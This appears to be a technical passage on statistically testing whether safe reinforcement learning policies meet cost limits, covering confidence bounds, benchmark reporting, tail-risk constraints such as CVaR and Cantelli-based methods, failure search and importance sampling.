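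Other methods train several critics and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which learns from a fixed dataset, estimates cost as the critics' average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. According to the paper, cost needs this more than reward because a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas the algorithm compares the cost critic's predicted values with a limit. The higher cost estimates mean that fewer policies count as safe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains its critic to predict at least a chosen minimum cost, on average, for unsafe actions and for actions outside the dataset. This method doesn't rely on disagreement between critics, but someone has to choose the minimum.

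*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) screens actions at deployment using the highest of four critics' cost predictions, which it describes as a heuristic. If the four errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all four predictions would be too low only one time in 16. But critics trained on the same data share its gaps. If the data contain no collisions, all four can predict a cost of zero, which makes the highest prediction zero too.

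## Estimating expected cost from a finite number of episodes

When engineers freeze a policy, run it for $N$ fresh episodes and average the total costs, the result differs from the policy's expected cost per episode in the test environment, $J_C$, only by sampling error. Here $J_C$ is undiscounted, as in the benchmarks.

### The sample mean and its standard error

Let $X_1,\dots,X_N$ be the total costs of the $N$ episodes. The sample mean and the sample standard deviation are

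$$\bar X=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N X_i,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N(X_i-\bar X)^2}.$$

The standard error, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt N$, estimates the typical distance between $\bar X$ and $J_C$. With 30 episodes and a standard deviation of 40, it is 7.3.

The sample size is the number of episodes, not the number of steps, because steps within an episode depend on each other. A robot that is among the hazards now will probably still be there at the next step. Policies A and B from the first section both spend 2.5% of their steps among the hazards, so treating the 30,000 steps in 30 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 for either policy. The true standard error is zero for policy A, whose episodes all cost 25, and 28.5 for policy B, whose unsafe steps all fall in one episode out of 40.

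The episodes must be independent. *CORE-RL* gives a good example of this, with a simulator that starts each episode from a new random state and redraws all the noise. Parallel simulation can bias the sample in a less obvious way. If an engineer starts 1,000 episodes at once and keeps the first 30 to finish, short episodes will be overrepresented, and these may have unusual costs. Deciding in advance which episodes count and running all of them to the end avoids this bias.

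### Three upper bounds

A sample mean below the limit $d$ is weak evidence that $J_C$ is below $d$ when the standard error is 7.3. A stronger test is to add a margin to the sample mean and check whether the sum is still below $d$. The margin should be large enough that $J_C$ exceeds the sum in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of repeated tests, with $\alpha=0.05$ for 95% confidence.

The most familiar margin comes from Student's t distribution:

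$$J_C\le\bar X+t_{N-1,\,1-\alpha}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The multiplier $t_{N-1,\,1-\alpha}$ is 1.70 for 30 episodes and approaches 1.645 as $N$ grows. This bound is exact if episode costs follow a normal distribution. For other distributions with finite variance, it becomes accurate as $N$ grows, but how large $N$ has to be can't be determined from the formula.

Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent episodes and a known largest possible cost $b$, with zero as the smallest. The chance that the sample mean falls short of $J_C$ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $\exp(-2N\epsilon^2/b^2)$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

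$$J_C\le\bar X+b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

The margin doesn't depend on the data, so a policy whose cost barely varies gets the same margin as one whose cost alternates between 0 and 1,000.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that makes use of the sample standard deviation under the same assumptions:

$$J_C\le\bar X+\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{N}}+\frac{7\,b\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(N-1)}.$$

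The first part of the margin resembles the t margin. The second depends on $b$ but shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$, so it matters less as $N$ grows.

Suppose that episode costs lie between 0 and 1,000 and that the sample standard deviation is 40. The margins at 95% confidence are:

| Episodes | Student's t | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 223 | 317 |
| 300 | 3.8 | 71 | 35 |
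| 3,000 | 1.2 | 22 | 4.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.38 | 7.1 | 0.91 |

With 30 episodes and a cost limit of 25, neither strict bound can show that any policy meets the limit, even one with zero cost in every episode. Reducing the Hoeffding margin to 5 takes about 60,000 episodes, or 60 million steps, six times the length of P3O's training run. The empirical Bernstein bound reaches the same margin with about 2,900 episodes.

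It may seem odd that the bound that uses more information is the worst of the three at $N=30$. The reason lies in the proof, which has two steps. Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality, an older bound that requires the true variance. If someone knew that the true standard deviation was at most 40, Bennett's margin would be 51. Since nobody knows this, the second step replaces the true standard deviation with an upper confidence limit,

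$$\hat\sigma+b\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{N-1}}.$$

For 30 episodes this limit is 544, which gives no useful information about the variance because no distribution between 0 and 1,000 has a standard deviation above 500. For 3,000 episodes the limit falls to 90. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that $\ln(2/\alpha)$ appears in place of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ because the two steps share the permitted error. It also mentions a later refinement that replaces $N-1$ with $N$ in the last term, which lowers the margin at $N=30$ only from 317 to 307.

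Maurer and Pontil's proof doesn't require identically distributed episodes. An engineer can therefore run one episode in each of 3,000 different obstacle layouts, and the bound will apply to the average expected cost over those layouts.

### How the t bound fails

If 2% of a policy's episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the true mean cost is 20. The chance of seeing no cost in 30 episodes is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-based upper bound is also zero. The bound therefore falls below the true mean about 55% of the time, although it is meant to do so at most 5% of the time.

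The t bound becomes more reliable only slowly as the number of episodes grows. For this policy, it fails in about 15% of tests with 300 episodes and about 6% of tests with 3,000. A typical test with 3,000 episodes contains 60 of the high-cost episodes, which is enough for the normal approximation to be reasonable.

A sample with some ordinary variation is no safer. If a policy has the same 2% risk and the costs of its other episodes have a standard deviation of 40, 55% of tests will still contain only ordinary episodes. In those tests, there is no sign that the true mean is almost 20 higher than it appears, and a margin of 12 will usually be too small to cover the difference.

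Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound both survive this example, because their margins allow for expensive episodes that the test happened to miss.

### Tighter bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a method that removes much of the excess from the strict margins. It works by betting against each candidate value $m$ of the true mean. Someone who makes a lot of money betting that costs are lower than $m$ can rule out $m$.

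For an upper bound, the bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each episode multiplies it by $1+\lambda(m-X_i)$. The capital after $N$ episodes is

$$W_N(m)=\prod_{i=1}^N\big[1+\lambda\,(m-X_i)\big],\qquad 0\le\lambda\le\frac{1}{b-m}.$$

Low-cost episodes increase the capital and high-cost ones reduce it, but the cap on $\lambda$ keeps it from going negative. If the true mean is $m$ or higher, the bets don't make money on average, so the expected capital never exceeds 1. The chance that the capital reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore the largest $m$ for which the capital has not reached 20.

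Suppose that in a test of 30 episodes, 24 have zero cost and six have a cost of 100. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 41. Betting the maximum on every episode rules out all means above 114, but this is risky because a single episode with a cost of 1,000 would have wiped out the capital. Betting half the maximum gives a bound of 191. Splitting the starting capital evenly between the two strategies gives a bound of about 130, and an episode with a cost of 1,000 would then wipe out only the capital in the first strategy. On the same data, Hoeffding's bound is 243 and the empirical Bernstein bound is 337.

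Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use more refined strategies that choose each bet from the earlier observations. Choosing a bet after seeing its outcome would invalidate the bound. In their simulations, the betting intervals were much narrower than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that one can write both older intervals as special cases of betting.

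Such improvements have a limit. Suppose a policy costs 1,000 in 9.4% of episodes and nothing otherwise, so its mean cost is 94. It has a 5.2% chance of completing 30 episodes without any cost, so a method that reported a bound below 94 after 30 clean episodes would be wrong about this policy too often. The best possible bound after 30 clean episodes is about 95, which the maximum bet also gives. Bringing the bound below 25 takes at least 119 clean episodes. No formula can close the remaining gap between 95 and the t bound of zero without assuming something about rare episodes.

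Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also treat sampling without replacement from a fixed list. This applies when a developer has, say, 10,000 recorded traffic scenarios, each with a fixed cost for the policy, and wants the average over only those scenarios. The bounds are tighter in this case because each test leaves fewer scenarios with unknown costs.

### Checking the result after every episode

All the margins in the table are calculated for an $N$ fixed in advance. Checking the bound as results arrive and stopping as soon as it falls below the limit gives a bad policy many chances to pass. For example, suppose the limit is 15 for the policy with a 2% risk and a true mean of 20. An engineer who computes the t bound after every episode, starting with the tenth, will approve the policy at the first check if the first ten episodes are clean, which happens 82% of the time. Even with normally distributed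 costs, if the true mean is exactly at the limit and the engineer keeps running episodes, the t bound will eventually fall below the limit.

One repair is to divide the permitted error probability $\alpha$ among all possible stopping times, for instance by giving the bound after episode $n$ an error probability of $\alpha/[n(n+1)]$, which sums to $\alpha$ over all $n$. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 223 to 405 at 30 episodes, and from 22 to 56 at 3,000.

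The betting method handles this problem more efficiently. Under the true mean, the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The bound of 130 in the example above therefore holds even if the engineer checks after every episode and chooses when to stop. Statisticians call a series of such bounds a confidence sequence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas first construct confidence sequences, then tune them for tests of a fixed length, where somewhat tighter bounds are possible.

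With a confidence sequence, an engineer can stop testing early but cannot change the policy during the test, because episodes run before the change would measure only the old policy's cost.

### The dispute over strict bounds

Researchers disagree about whether strict bounds are too wide to be useful. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give Hoeffding's inequality for their estimator but write that strict intervals are "usually too pessimistic", so people use normal approximations in practice. They also use normal approximations in their own experiments. The table shows why someone might prefer them. A test that rejects every policy doesn't help anyone choose between policies, and the t bound is roughly right with a few hundred episodes of a well-behaved policy.

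The problem is worse in Jiang and Li's setting, where they estimate one policy's value from another policy's trajectories. The range of their estimate depends on products of probability ratios and can be very large. Here, the episodes come from the policy being tested, so the range is the largest possible episode cost.

*CORE-RL* argues the opposite for failure rates. It calls normal approximations "strictly unsafe for critical reliability guarantees", because their intervals miss the true value too often when failures are very rare or very common. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, also want guarantees that hold for any distribution, and argue that these are informative at realistic sample sizes. They bound a policy's performance on new tasks, which requires sampling both tasks and episodes. In their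 introductory example, an agent must cross a track without slipping, and the slip probability varies by task. With 250 tasks and 1,000 episodes per task, the guarantee at 99% confidence closely follows the true curve. They add that the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of state or action dimensions. This is also true of all the bounds above, since they use only one number per episode.

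Part of the disagreement comes from the quantity being measured. Hoeffding's bound requires a number of episodes proportional to $(b/\epsilon)^2$, where $b$ is the range of the quantity and $\epsilon$ is the desired margin. A success probability has a range of 1, and a margin of 0.05 is often good enough, so $b/\epsilon$ is 20. For an episode cost between 0 and 1,000 with a limit of 25, a margin of 5 is already coarse, yet $b/\epsilon$ is 200, so the bound requires 100 times as many episodes.

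*CORE-RL*'s reward bounds show how loose a guaranteed bound can be when the assumed range is too wide. With 10,000 episodes, one policy in the PointGoal task had a mean reward of 26.99 under mild noise and 2.54 under strong noise. The lower bounds were −273.00 and −297.45. Each is about 300 below the mean, which implies an assumed reward range of about 20,000. If the standard deviation were 10, an empirical Bernstein bound with the same range and confidence level would be about 25 below the mean. The reported bounds are so low more because of the choice of bound and range than because a guarantee was required.

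A designer can also shrink the range of possible costs. If the robot shuts down once its cost reaches 100, no episode can cost more than 100, and a Hoeffding margin of 5 requires 600 episodes instead of 60,000. The deployed system must have the same shutdown, because capping costs only in the test would hide how far above 100 they could go in deployment.

Normal approximations are easiest to justify when episodes take a long time to collect. If a step takes 0.05 seconds on a real robot, 60,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about 35 days of continuous operation. The same test may be quick in simulation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and simulates around a million steps per second on its faster tasks. At that speed, 60,000 episodes take about a minute. The paper's training runs last 500 million steps, so the test would add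 12% to the number of steps. A t bound from 30 simulated episodes is hard to defend when a strict bound needs so little extra computation.

### Training seeds and test episodes

Most published intervals, like the ± figures for P3O, describe how much results vary across training seeds. Each seed produces a different policy, so these intervals don't measure the uncertainty in any one policy's cost.

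Suppose that there are $K$ seeds and $N$ test episodes for each of the resulting policies. Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation of the policies' true costs and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation of cost between episodes of one policy. The overall average then has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{KN}.$$

More test episodes reduce only the second term. With $K=10$, $N=128$, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}=10$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}=40$, the standard error is 3.35, and an unlimited number of test episodes would lower it only to 3.16. Researchers who want to know how an algorithm performs on average should therefore train more policies.

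Someone who has to deploy one of these policies needs to know that policy's cost, and adding more seeds doesn't measure it. If nine of ten policies have a true cost of 10 and the tenth has a true cost of 50, the average is 14, and the usual 95% interval across seeds runs from about 5 to 23. That interval is entirely below the limit of 25, although one policy in ten has a cost of twice the limit. To detect this, the tester has to evaluate each policy separately, with enough episodes for each.

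To measure how many seeds a comparison of algorithms needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and computed the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks and over both reward and cost, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it fell slowly after that. For a cost near 25, a half-width of 22% is 5.5. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A small sample can miss the variation that the interval is supposed to measure, just as 30 episodes from a policy with a 2% risk can all be clean.

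### What benchmarks report

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that succeeded Safety Gym and is now the most widely used for robots with continuous controls. Its main results come from 10 evaluation iterations with several seeds (three in one comparison). The tables give mean costs without confidence intervals and mark each mean as within or over the limit of 25. One algorithm is marked as within the limit in PointGoal with a mean of 24.66, and another as over it in a running task with a mean of 25.23. If the standard deviation were 40, even the t bound would require about 37,000 episodes to confirm that a policy's expected cost is under the limit when its sample mean is 24.66.

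The same tables compare different implementations of the same algorithm. In PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 1.50 times the limit in the new code and 0.77 times the limit in OpenAI's older code. The difference could be due to the code, the seeds or the test episodes, and readers can't tell which without intervals.

Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms keep average costs within the limit in the speed-limited tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian does so only when its cost is averaged over six tasks, which gives 24.4. Its cost on the humanoid was 59.85, well above the limit.

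For each result, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides cost by the cost limit and averages this ratio over three limits, three seeds and 20 test episodes. It calls an agent safe if the average is below 1. An agent with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 at the three limits averages 0.9, so it counts as safe despite exceeding one limit by 50%.

Newer benchmarks vary in how thoroughly they test policies. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-grid tasks, uses five seeds with 10 to 50 test episodes each. It computes intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. With five seeds, a simple bootstrap interval is typically more than a third narrower than the t interval, so it tends to understate the uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues use ten seeds, average the final policy's cost over 128 episodes, and call a policy safe if its mean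 cost is below 25. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests much more thoroughly. For each seed, it chooses one version of the policy using ten episodes at a time, then runs that version for 1,000 further episodes.

The table applies these episode counts to the standard example, where costs range from 0 to 1,000 with a standard deviation of 40. It counts each Safety-Gymnasium evaluation iteration as one episode per policy. The strict margin is the smaller of the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein margins.

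| Source | Seeds | Test episodes per policy | t margin | Strict margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety-Gymnasium* | 3 or more | 10 | 23 | 387 |
| *Datasets and Benchmarks* | 3 | 20 | 15 | 274 |
| *PowerZooJax* | 5 | 10–50 | 9.5–23 | 173–387 |
| *CRAX* | 10 | 128 | 5.9 | 77 |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable* | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 12 |
| *CORE-RL* | 1 | 10,000 | 0.66 | 1.9 |

The first four were designed to compare algorithms, and a modest number of episodes per policy can be enough for that. Their "safe" labels are harder to justify, since readers will naturally take them to be about the policies. *CORE-RL*, by contrast, trains one policy per algorithm and tests it on 10,000 episodes per noise setting, which gives precise results for that policy but very little information about the algorithm.

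*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* summarizes some measures with the interquartile mean across seeds, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results. This makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but the worst quarter is the important one for safety. The paper makes up for this by also reporting the lowest safety rate of any seed and the largest violation in all 10,000 episodes.

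## Constraints on rare and extreme costs

A limit on expected cost allows an occasional disastrous episode, so some designers instead limit how often an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, or limit the average cost of the worst episodes. Both quantities are hard to estimate from a small sample because they depend on rare events.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let $X$ be the total cost of an episode and $\varepsilon$ a small fraction, such as 2%. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceed:

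$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon=\min\{\eta:\mathbb{P}(X>\eta)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon\le\ell$ is the same as requiring $\mathbb{P}(X>\ell)\le\varepsilon$. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. A convenient formula for it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min_\eta\Big(\eta+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,X-\eta)\big]\Big),$$

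where the minimum occurs at $\eta=\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon$. Both measures come from finance.

The table applies them to two policies from the first section. Policy A incurs a cost of 25 in every episode, while policy B incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest.

| | Expected cost | VaR, 5% | CVaR, 5% | VaR, 2% | CVaR, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
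| Policy B | 25 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Policy B appears safer by value-at-risk at 5%, because all of its disasters fall within the worst 5% of episodes, which are included in CVaR but not in value-at-risk. CVaR is never below value-at-risk, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the same limit on value-at-risk.

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) builds a trust-region method around a CVaR constraint. Because estimating CVaR from samples is demanding, the paper assumes that the total cost follows a normal distribution. CVaR then equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which is 2.42 at the 2% level. For policy B, this formula gives a CVaR of 403, while the true value is 1,000.

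Some designers count any unsafe step as a failure. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the whole trajectory to stay in a safe set with high probability. Estimates of this probability's gradient are very noisy. As a compromise between this constraint and the stricter limit on expected unsafe steps from the first section, they limit the expected number of sliding windows of consecutive steps that contain an unsafe step.

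For intermediate window lengths, this constraint can be stricter than both constraints it is meant to combine. Suppose a failure is 40 consecutive unsafe steps in the middle of a 1,000-step episode, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The original constraint allows failures in 5% of episodes, and the limit on unsafe steps allows them in 0.125%. With windows of 101 steps, each failure affects 140 windows, so the windowed constraint allows failures in only 0.036% of episodes. Chen and Paternain's algorithm avoids this problem because it uses the windows only to reward safe behavior, and adjusts the size of that reward based on how often whole episodes are safe. They report a better trade-off between reward and safety than with either of the other constraints.

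### An exact bound from counting failures

Suppose an engineer runs a frozen policy for $N$ independent episodes and $k$ of them fail, meaning that their cost exceeds $\ell$. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing at most $k$ failures is

$$\mathbb{P}(K\le k;\,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}.$$

This chance falls as $p$ rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance equals $\alpha$. The engineer rules out any higher failure probability because it would produce this few failures in less than a fraction $\alpha$ of tests.

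The bound is valid because the engineer rules out the true $p$ in less than a fraction $\alpha$ of tests. If $k^*$ is the largest number of failures that would lead to this mistake, then $\mathbb{P}(K\le k^*;\,p)<\alpha$ by definition. Schnitzer and colleagues use this bound, as does *CORE-RL*, which computes it as a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$.

With no failures, the sum has only one term, $(1-p)^N$. Setting it equal to $\alpha$ gives

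$$p\le1-\alpha^{1/N}.$$

At 95% confidence, 30 episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. For a larger number of episodes $N$, the bound is close to $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows how many failure-free episodes are needed to rule out failure rates above each listed value.

| Failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
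| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

As with the fixed-length bounds in the previous section, the engineer has to choose $N$ before the test. If someone plans 299 episodes, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a policy with a true failure rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A safe policy can also fail the test. A policy that fails in 0.5% of episodes, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure.

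The formula also works for rare successes. *REIN* (2026) applies it to language models, showing that a model that gets a question wrong 64 times in a row could still have as high as a 4.6% chance of answering it correctly.

Similar reasoning gives a bound on value-at-risk. The highest cost in 149 episodes is at least the 2% value-at-risk with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 149 costs fall below it is at most $0.98^{149}$, or 4.9%. This bound holds even if the largest possible cost is unknown. CVaR is harder to bound, since it also depends on how high the costs are in the worst episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 0.2% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a 2% CVaR of 100, and it has a 5% chance of completing about 1,500 episodes without any cost. Showing with 95% confidence that the CVaR is below 100 therefore takes at least that many episodes.

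### A constraint from the mean and variance

Training on failure counts is difficult for the same reason as testing with them. When a batch contains no failures, the estimated gradient of the failure probability is zero. Tangri and Calliess's Canary method bounds the failure probability using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the episode cost.

The method rests on Cantelli's inequality. Let $h=\ell-\mu$ be the gap between the limit and the mean, assumed positive. If $X-\mu\ge h$, then $(X-\mu+u)^2\ge(h+u)^2$ for every $u\ge0$. By Markov's inequality,

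$$\mathbb{P}(X-\mu\ge h)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu+u)^2]}{(h+u)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(h+u)^2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $u=\sigma^2/h$, which gives

$$\mathbb{P}(X\ge\ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

Requiring the right side to be at most $\varepsilon$ and rearranging gives Canary's constraint,

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2,\qquad\mu\le\ell.$$

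At $\varepsilon=0.02$, the limit has to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. With a normal distribution, 2.05 would be enough. If the limit is 150 and the standard deviation is 10, Canary requires a mean of at most 80, compared with 129 under the normal assumption.

No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. If 2% of episodes cost 150 and the rest cost 78.6, the mean is 80, the standard deviation is 10, and exactly 2% of episodes reach the limit. Tangri and Calliess point out that every policy that satisfies their constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint, and therefore the value-at-risk constraint. The reverse is not true, so the method can reject policies that are safe enough.

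Canary's updates follow CPO's, which work with costs that add up step by step. The squared total cost doesn't have this form, but one can rewrite it. If $y_t$ is the undiscounted cost accumulated before step $t$, then

$$X^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

For costs of 1, 3 and 2, the terms are 1, 15 and 20, which sum to $6^2=36$. The agent's state has to include $y_t$ because the same action adds more to the sum when earlier costs were higher. When no step within the trust region can meet the constraints, Canary ignores reward and only reduces the violation, much like CPO's recovery step. Its worst-case bound on each update, described earlier, has the same weaknesses as CPO's.

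### How noisy the three estimates are

Tangri and Calliess compare estimates by their relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the true value. The true probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit is $p$, the permitted probability is $\varepsilon$, and the probability that an episode has any cost is $f$. Estimating $p$ by counting failures in $N$ episodes gives a relative variance of $(1-p)/(pN)$, or about $1/(pN)$ when failures are rare. Each of the three constraints uses only some of the episodes in a batch.

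| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance, up to constants | Contributing episodes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure indicator | Those above the limit | $1/(pN)$ | 10 |
| CVaR | The worst fraction $\varepsilon$ | $1/(\varepsilon N)$ | 20 |
| Cantelli | Those with any cost | $1/(fN)$ | 1,000 |

The last column assumes $p=1\%$, $\varepsilon=2\%$ and $f=1$. As the permitted failure rate shrinks, the first two estimates become noisier, while the Cantelli estimate doesn't. Measurements in one of the paper's test environments followed this pattern.

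The advantage depends on dense costs, meaning most episodes have some cost. If only 1% of episodes have any cost, $f$ is 0.01 and the Cantelli estimate is noisy too. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge this limitation.

The result also assumes, roughly, that a few extreme episodes don't dominate the average squared cost, so dense costs alone are not sufficient. Suppose that 3% of episodes cost 1,000 and all others cost 10. Every episode has some cost, so $f=1$, but the relative variance of the average squared cost is about $32/N$, the same as for counting failures. In 40% of 30-episode batches, all the costs are 10 and the estimated standard deviation is zero. With a limit of 150, the policy appears to satisfy the constraint easily in these batches, although it fails more often than the permitted 2%. Canary's estimates are therefore most useful when failures are the upper end of a continuous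 range, as with energy use, and much less useful when the costs of ordinary episodes give no sign of a possible catastrophe.

### Canary's experiments

The experiments used three simulated environments. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and the cost is the energy it uses. PointGoal is the navigation task from earlier sections. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The cost limits were 150 for EcoAnt, 100 for PointGoal and 5.5 for IcyLake, and at most 2% of episodes could exceed them.

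Tangri and Calliess trained each method with 30 seeds per environment. PPO does not use the constraint. CPO limits the failure rate by counting failures. CPPO limits CVaR with an adjustable penalty, and CVaR-CPO limits it with a trust region. The violation rates and rewards are averages over the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt violations | EcoAnt reward | PointGoal violations | PointGoal reward | IcyLake violations | IcyLake reward | Seeds within 2% (of 90) |
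|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 | 82 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 | 2 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.0 | 15 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 | 42 |
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 | 0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every environment. The policies were still changing while these rates were recorded, so the 82 seeds do not count as tests of 82 finished policies.

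At least one seed in IcyLake was far above 2%. The mean violation rate there was 1.6%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation across seeds of nearly 4 points. For the spread to be that large with such a low mean, at least one seed must have exceeded the cost limit in roughly 9% of episodes or more.

In EcoAnt, Canary earned only 40% of CPO's reward and 6% of PPO's. Any method that meets the limit must lose some reward, but Canary was also more cautious than the task required. In a separate test on IcyLake with 500 seeds, its violation rates settled at a half to a quarter of the permitted rate. The comparison doesn't show whether CPO could have met the 2% limit while losing less reward, because every method trained with the same threshold. In PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had as many seeds within the limit as Canary and a higher average reward, although the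 difference in reward is within the noise.

Cantelli's inequality doesn't explain all of Canary's safety either. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed violated Canary's own constraint on average over the second half of training. The cost limit was a median of 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, instead of the required seven. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that failure rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower because the cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case.

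But they were far from normal. A normal distribution predicts a failure rate of around $10^{-9}$ at 6.1 standard deviations and $10^{-7}$ at 5.0. The measured rates were about two million times higher in EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher in PointGoal. This is strong evidence against using a normal distribution to estimate rare failures, as Kim and Oh's constraint does, even if the approximation is adequate near the mean.

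### Searching for failures

For very rare failures, random testing can take longer than training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. Training took about 300,000 episodes, after which a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. An equally long random test would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

One method searches for dangerous starting conditions using a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from each one. It draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest prediction, and repeats this until the agent fails. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so the network is trained on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent.

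| | Random episodes per failure | Search episodes per failure | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failures during training. For one humanoid agent, none of these conditions produced a failure, although the agent still fell from others.

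A successful search proves that the policy can fail, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If the fifth starting condition leads to a crash, that condition might come up every day or once in a million trips. An engineer also can't put one failure in five episodes into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula requires episodes drawn at random from normal operation. An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret too, because it may not have covered the conditions that cause failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

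### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous situations, but it records how much more often than normal each one appears in the test. Let $P(x)$ be the normal probability of scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $F_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i.$$

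If $q(x)$ is positive wherever a failure can happen, it cancels in the expected value of this estimate, which then equals the normal failure rate. The weights correct for how the scenarios are chosen, and the policy is the same in all of them.

For example, suppose 1% of a car's trips are on icy roads. The car crashes on 5% of icy trips and never on dry roads, so its overall crash rate is 0.05%. A test on randomly chosen trips has one crash per 2,000 trips on average. If half of the test trips are icy instead, 1,000 trips contain about 25 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$, so the estimated crash rate is $25 \times 0.02/1000$, or 0.05%.

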